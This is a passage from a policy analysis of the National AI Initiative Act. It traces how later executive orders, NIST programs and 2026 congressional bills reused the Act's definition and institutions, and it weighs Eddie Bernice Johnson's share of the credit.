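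Compliance with the Act is hard to test partly because only six of the 19 listed duties have a deadline or a fixed frequency. The other 13 are open-ended duties, such as promoting access to new technology across the government or taking part in developing standards. An auditor could assess how well an office performs such a duty, but could rarely show that it had missed one.

GAO also needed more help from the White House to go further, but officials from OSTP and OMB declined to meet its auditors. OSTP sent written comments, but OMB did not respond when GAO asked for its views on the draft.

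## What later AI policy took from the Act, and how Johnson was credited

Later presidents and lawmakers have reused the Act's definition of AI and built on several institutions it created or made permanent. There is much less evidence that later policies depended on the Act to exist. The toughest parts of the 2023 executive order on AI, including its requirements for AI companies, were based on other laws.

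### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The order draws on the Act's definition of AI, the NIST framework, the NAIRR and the research institutes.

The order cites the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) and quotes it. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet human-defined objectives. Several other terms in the order build on it, including "AI system", which means any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI.

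The definition mattered less to the order's most demanding rules, which applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order itself defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing serious risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

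The NIST framework had a larger role. NIST had 270 days to write a companion to it for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OMB had to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing partly on the framework. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and White House officials then had to coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. This went well beyond the Act, under which the framework is voluntary.

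The order also gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot consistent with the recommendations of the task force that the Act created. Agencies that NSF chose as partners had 45 days to report what computing power, data and software they could contribute. NSF also had 540 days to establish at least four research institutes in addition to the existing 25. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Trump rescinded the order.

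Much of the rest relied on laws that had nothing to do with Johnson's Act:

| Part of the order | Law it cited |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters | Defense Production Act |
| Reports from cloud companies on foreign customers training large models, and identity checks on foreign account holders | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
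| Yearly inventories of agencies' AI uses, and terms for AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act |
| Security reviews of federal data | Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary Government Data Act |
| AI safety and security board at Homeland Security | Homeland Security Act |

The first of these provisions required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Johnson's Act could not have supported such a rule, because it places no duties on AI developers.

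Biden also gave some coordinating and advisory work to bodies outside the Act. His order created an interagency council on agencies' own use of AI, with OMB's director as chair and OSTP's as vice chair, which makes sense because the Act has little on that subject. It is less clear why he asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI in research, since the Act had already set up an expert committee to advise the President on AI.

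### The definition under Trump

Trump kept the Act's definition of AI. On January 23, 2025, three days after rescinding Biden's order, he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new AI Action Plan. The order defines AI only by citing 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

Two presidents with opposing AI policies thus used the same definition, which suggests that it was more convenient than influential. Citing existing law saves drafting time and keeps an order consistent with the statutes agencies already follow. The wording was also not original to the Act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a nearly identical definition of an AI system in May 2019, ten months before Johnson introduced her bill.

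Trump's June 2, 2026, order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), neither defines AI nor cites the Act. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. NIST's director has only a consulting role.

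The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of this order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Trump therefore restored part of Biden's policy on powerful models without using the Act, just as Biden had used the Defense Production Act instead.

The definition may now change. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Agencies are to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

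The order's legal effect is smaller than the announcement suggests. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the new term incorporates the Act's definition of AI, and existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay the same. But the order also tells the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the Act's definition of AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the adviser had 60 days to do so, which put the deadline at the end of November. Only Congress can change the Act's definition, and doing so could also change the meaning of other laws and bills that refer to it.

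### NIST's consortium and the federal testing center

The Act is more useful to NIST as a source of authority for its AI Consortium. NIST announced the group, then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, three days after Biden signed his order, and it outlasted the order. In a notice of May 29, 2026, NIST (2026) dropped "Safety Institute" from the name, widened the group's research and invited new members.

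In the notice, NIST says the consortium supports the agency's directives under the Act, is in accordance with Executive Order 14179, and is "mandated by" the AI Action Plan. The Act is the only one of these three sources of authority that Congress passed, but NIST uses its strongest language for the Action Plan, a policy document. This suggests that the Act permits the consortium's work while the administration decides its direction.

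Even so, NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, which list six areas of focus. They include draft standards for testing AI, methods of evaluation, and chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the consortium's first phase. Another group will write templates for documenting data sets and models. This is similar to one of NIST's original tasks under the Act, which was to provide guidance on documenting the data sets used to train AI.

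The Act's link to the federal AI testing center is weaker. The center, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates the most advanced AI models. NIST renamed it from the U.S. AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to an Associated Press report that month, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

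The center does not seem to have its own statute. In early 2026, bills in both houses of Congress said that NIST "shall establish" a center with almost the same name, which would have been unnecessary if a law had already done so. The House bill would also require the center to avoid duplicating the AI work that NIST's laboratories do under the Act, so its sponsors evidently saw the two as separate. The Act gives NIST broad duties on AI measurement and standards that could cover some of the center's work, but it does not protect the center itself, and an administration can more easily rename or redirect an office that Congress has not written into law.

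### Bills that build on the Act

The House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would give the center that protection by adding it to Johnson's Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both from California, introduced the bill as H.R. 8516 on April 27, 2026. It would insert a new section 5304 after the Act's provisions on standards and define "artificial intelligence system" and "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

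Lieu and Obernolte's center has much in common with the Act's programs. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the center would gain no enforcement powers. Agencies could not use information that companies shared with the center to regulate those companies. The center's director would have to send Congress an annual budget summary, with goals, priorities and metrics, within 90 days of the President's budget request. The Act has similar rules for the Interagency Committee's spending report and strategic plan.

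The bill also follows the Act's approach to funding. It authorizes $10 million for fiscal year 2027, but the center depends on Congress appropriating the money. The center would expire six years after enactment, later than the Initiative's end date of January 1, 2031. Other sections cover the NAIRR, its pilot and the Energy Department's AI research.

The Senate bill, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, uses the National AI Initiative Act in more varied ways (U.S. Senate, 2026). Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell introduced it with a colleague from each party on February 26, 2026. The bill takes its definition of AI from the Act. It would also place the testing center in the law that governs NIST, directly after section 22A, which the Act created (U.S. Code, 2024).

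S. 3952 would also have OSTP work through the Act's Interagency Committee to list the government data sets most worth creating or improving for AI. It would set up a program for testing AI systems, with the NAIRR pilot or its successor among the partners. It would also protect the Energy Department's AI research program under the Act from unintended changes.

Young and Cantwell's Senate bill keeps the Act's 2020 definition of AI and adds one for an "AI system". The new definition covers systems that "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" with varying levels of autonomy. Unlike the Act's definition, it doesn't specify that humans define the objectives. It fits chatbots and AI agents better than the Act's wording, which is becoming outdated.

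These bills are good evidence that lawmakers of both parties see the Act as the natural place for federal AI research and standards policy. But they only show what their sponsors wanted, and neither had legal force when it was introduced.

### Which policies needed the Act

It is much harder to show that a policy would not exist without the Act than to show that it uses the Act's words or offices. The evidence that a policy depended on the Act is strongest for the NAIRR pilot. Biden ordered NSF to follow the recommendations of a task force that existed only because of the Act, and NSF could hardly have opened a pilot within 90 days without that earlier planning. But the Act required only a plan, and the idea already had sponsors in Congress. The Act probably made the pilot happen sooner and shaped its design. It is impossible to know whether NSF would have built something similar later without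 the Act.

It is harder to judge how much credit the Act deserves for NIST's AI risk framework. The Act set a deadline for the framework and required NIST to keep it up to date, a requirement that remained in force after Biden's order was revoked. But a president could have asked NIST for such a framework without an act of Congress. NIST published its widely used cybersecurity framework in 2014 in response to an executive order by President Obama, and Trump's 2019 order had already put the agency to work on AI standards.

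The case for crediting the Act is weakest for the research institutes, since NSF started the program before the Act passed. The Act gave the program a permanent legal basis, which may have helped it survive two changes of president, but Biden could have ordered four more institutes without the Act.

The Act gave later policymakers a shared vocabulary and some useful institutions, particularly for research and voluntary standards. The claim that it laid the groundwork for federal AI policy is fair for those subjects but wrong for the reporting rules in Biden's order and the model reviews in Trump's, which are the federal government's most direct attempts to deal with the dangers of powerful AI.

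### Johnson's share of the credit

Johnson died on December 31, 2023, two months after Biden signed his order. She has a strong claim to be the Act's main author, since the Act grew out of her bill and she helped negotiate the final text with the Senate.

But she had a lot of help. Frank Lucas gave the bill Republican support from the start, and it might not have advanced beyond Johnson's committee without Kendra Horn's amendment to the defense bill. Some of the Act's programs were also older than her bill.

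The NAIRR is the initiative that most plausibly owes its existence to the Act, but it came from the separate bill by Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill. Johnson and Sherrill can both take some credit for the task force's survival, since both were negotiators.

Johnson's bill had more influence on the Act's coordination system. Presidents have often worked around that system, as Biden did with his council on agencies' AI use and Trump did with his new AI task force. Later policy has therefore made more use of other parts of the Act than of her most distinctive contribution.

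Congress named the 2021 defense law that contains the Act after William "Mac" Thornberry, the retiring senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee. To amend the Act, H.R. 8516 has to cite the Thornberry law, and neither title includes Johnson's name.

NSF's Eddie Bernice Johnson INCLUDES Initiative, a program to widen access to science careers, formally honors Johnson for a different part of her work. The AI Act was also far from the largest science law passed while she was chair. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, roughly 17 times as much as the AI Act had.
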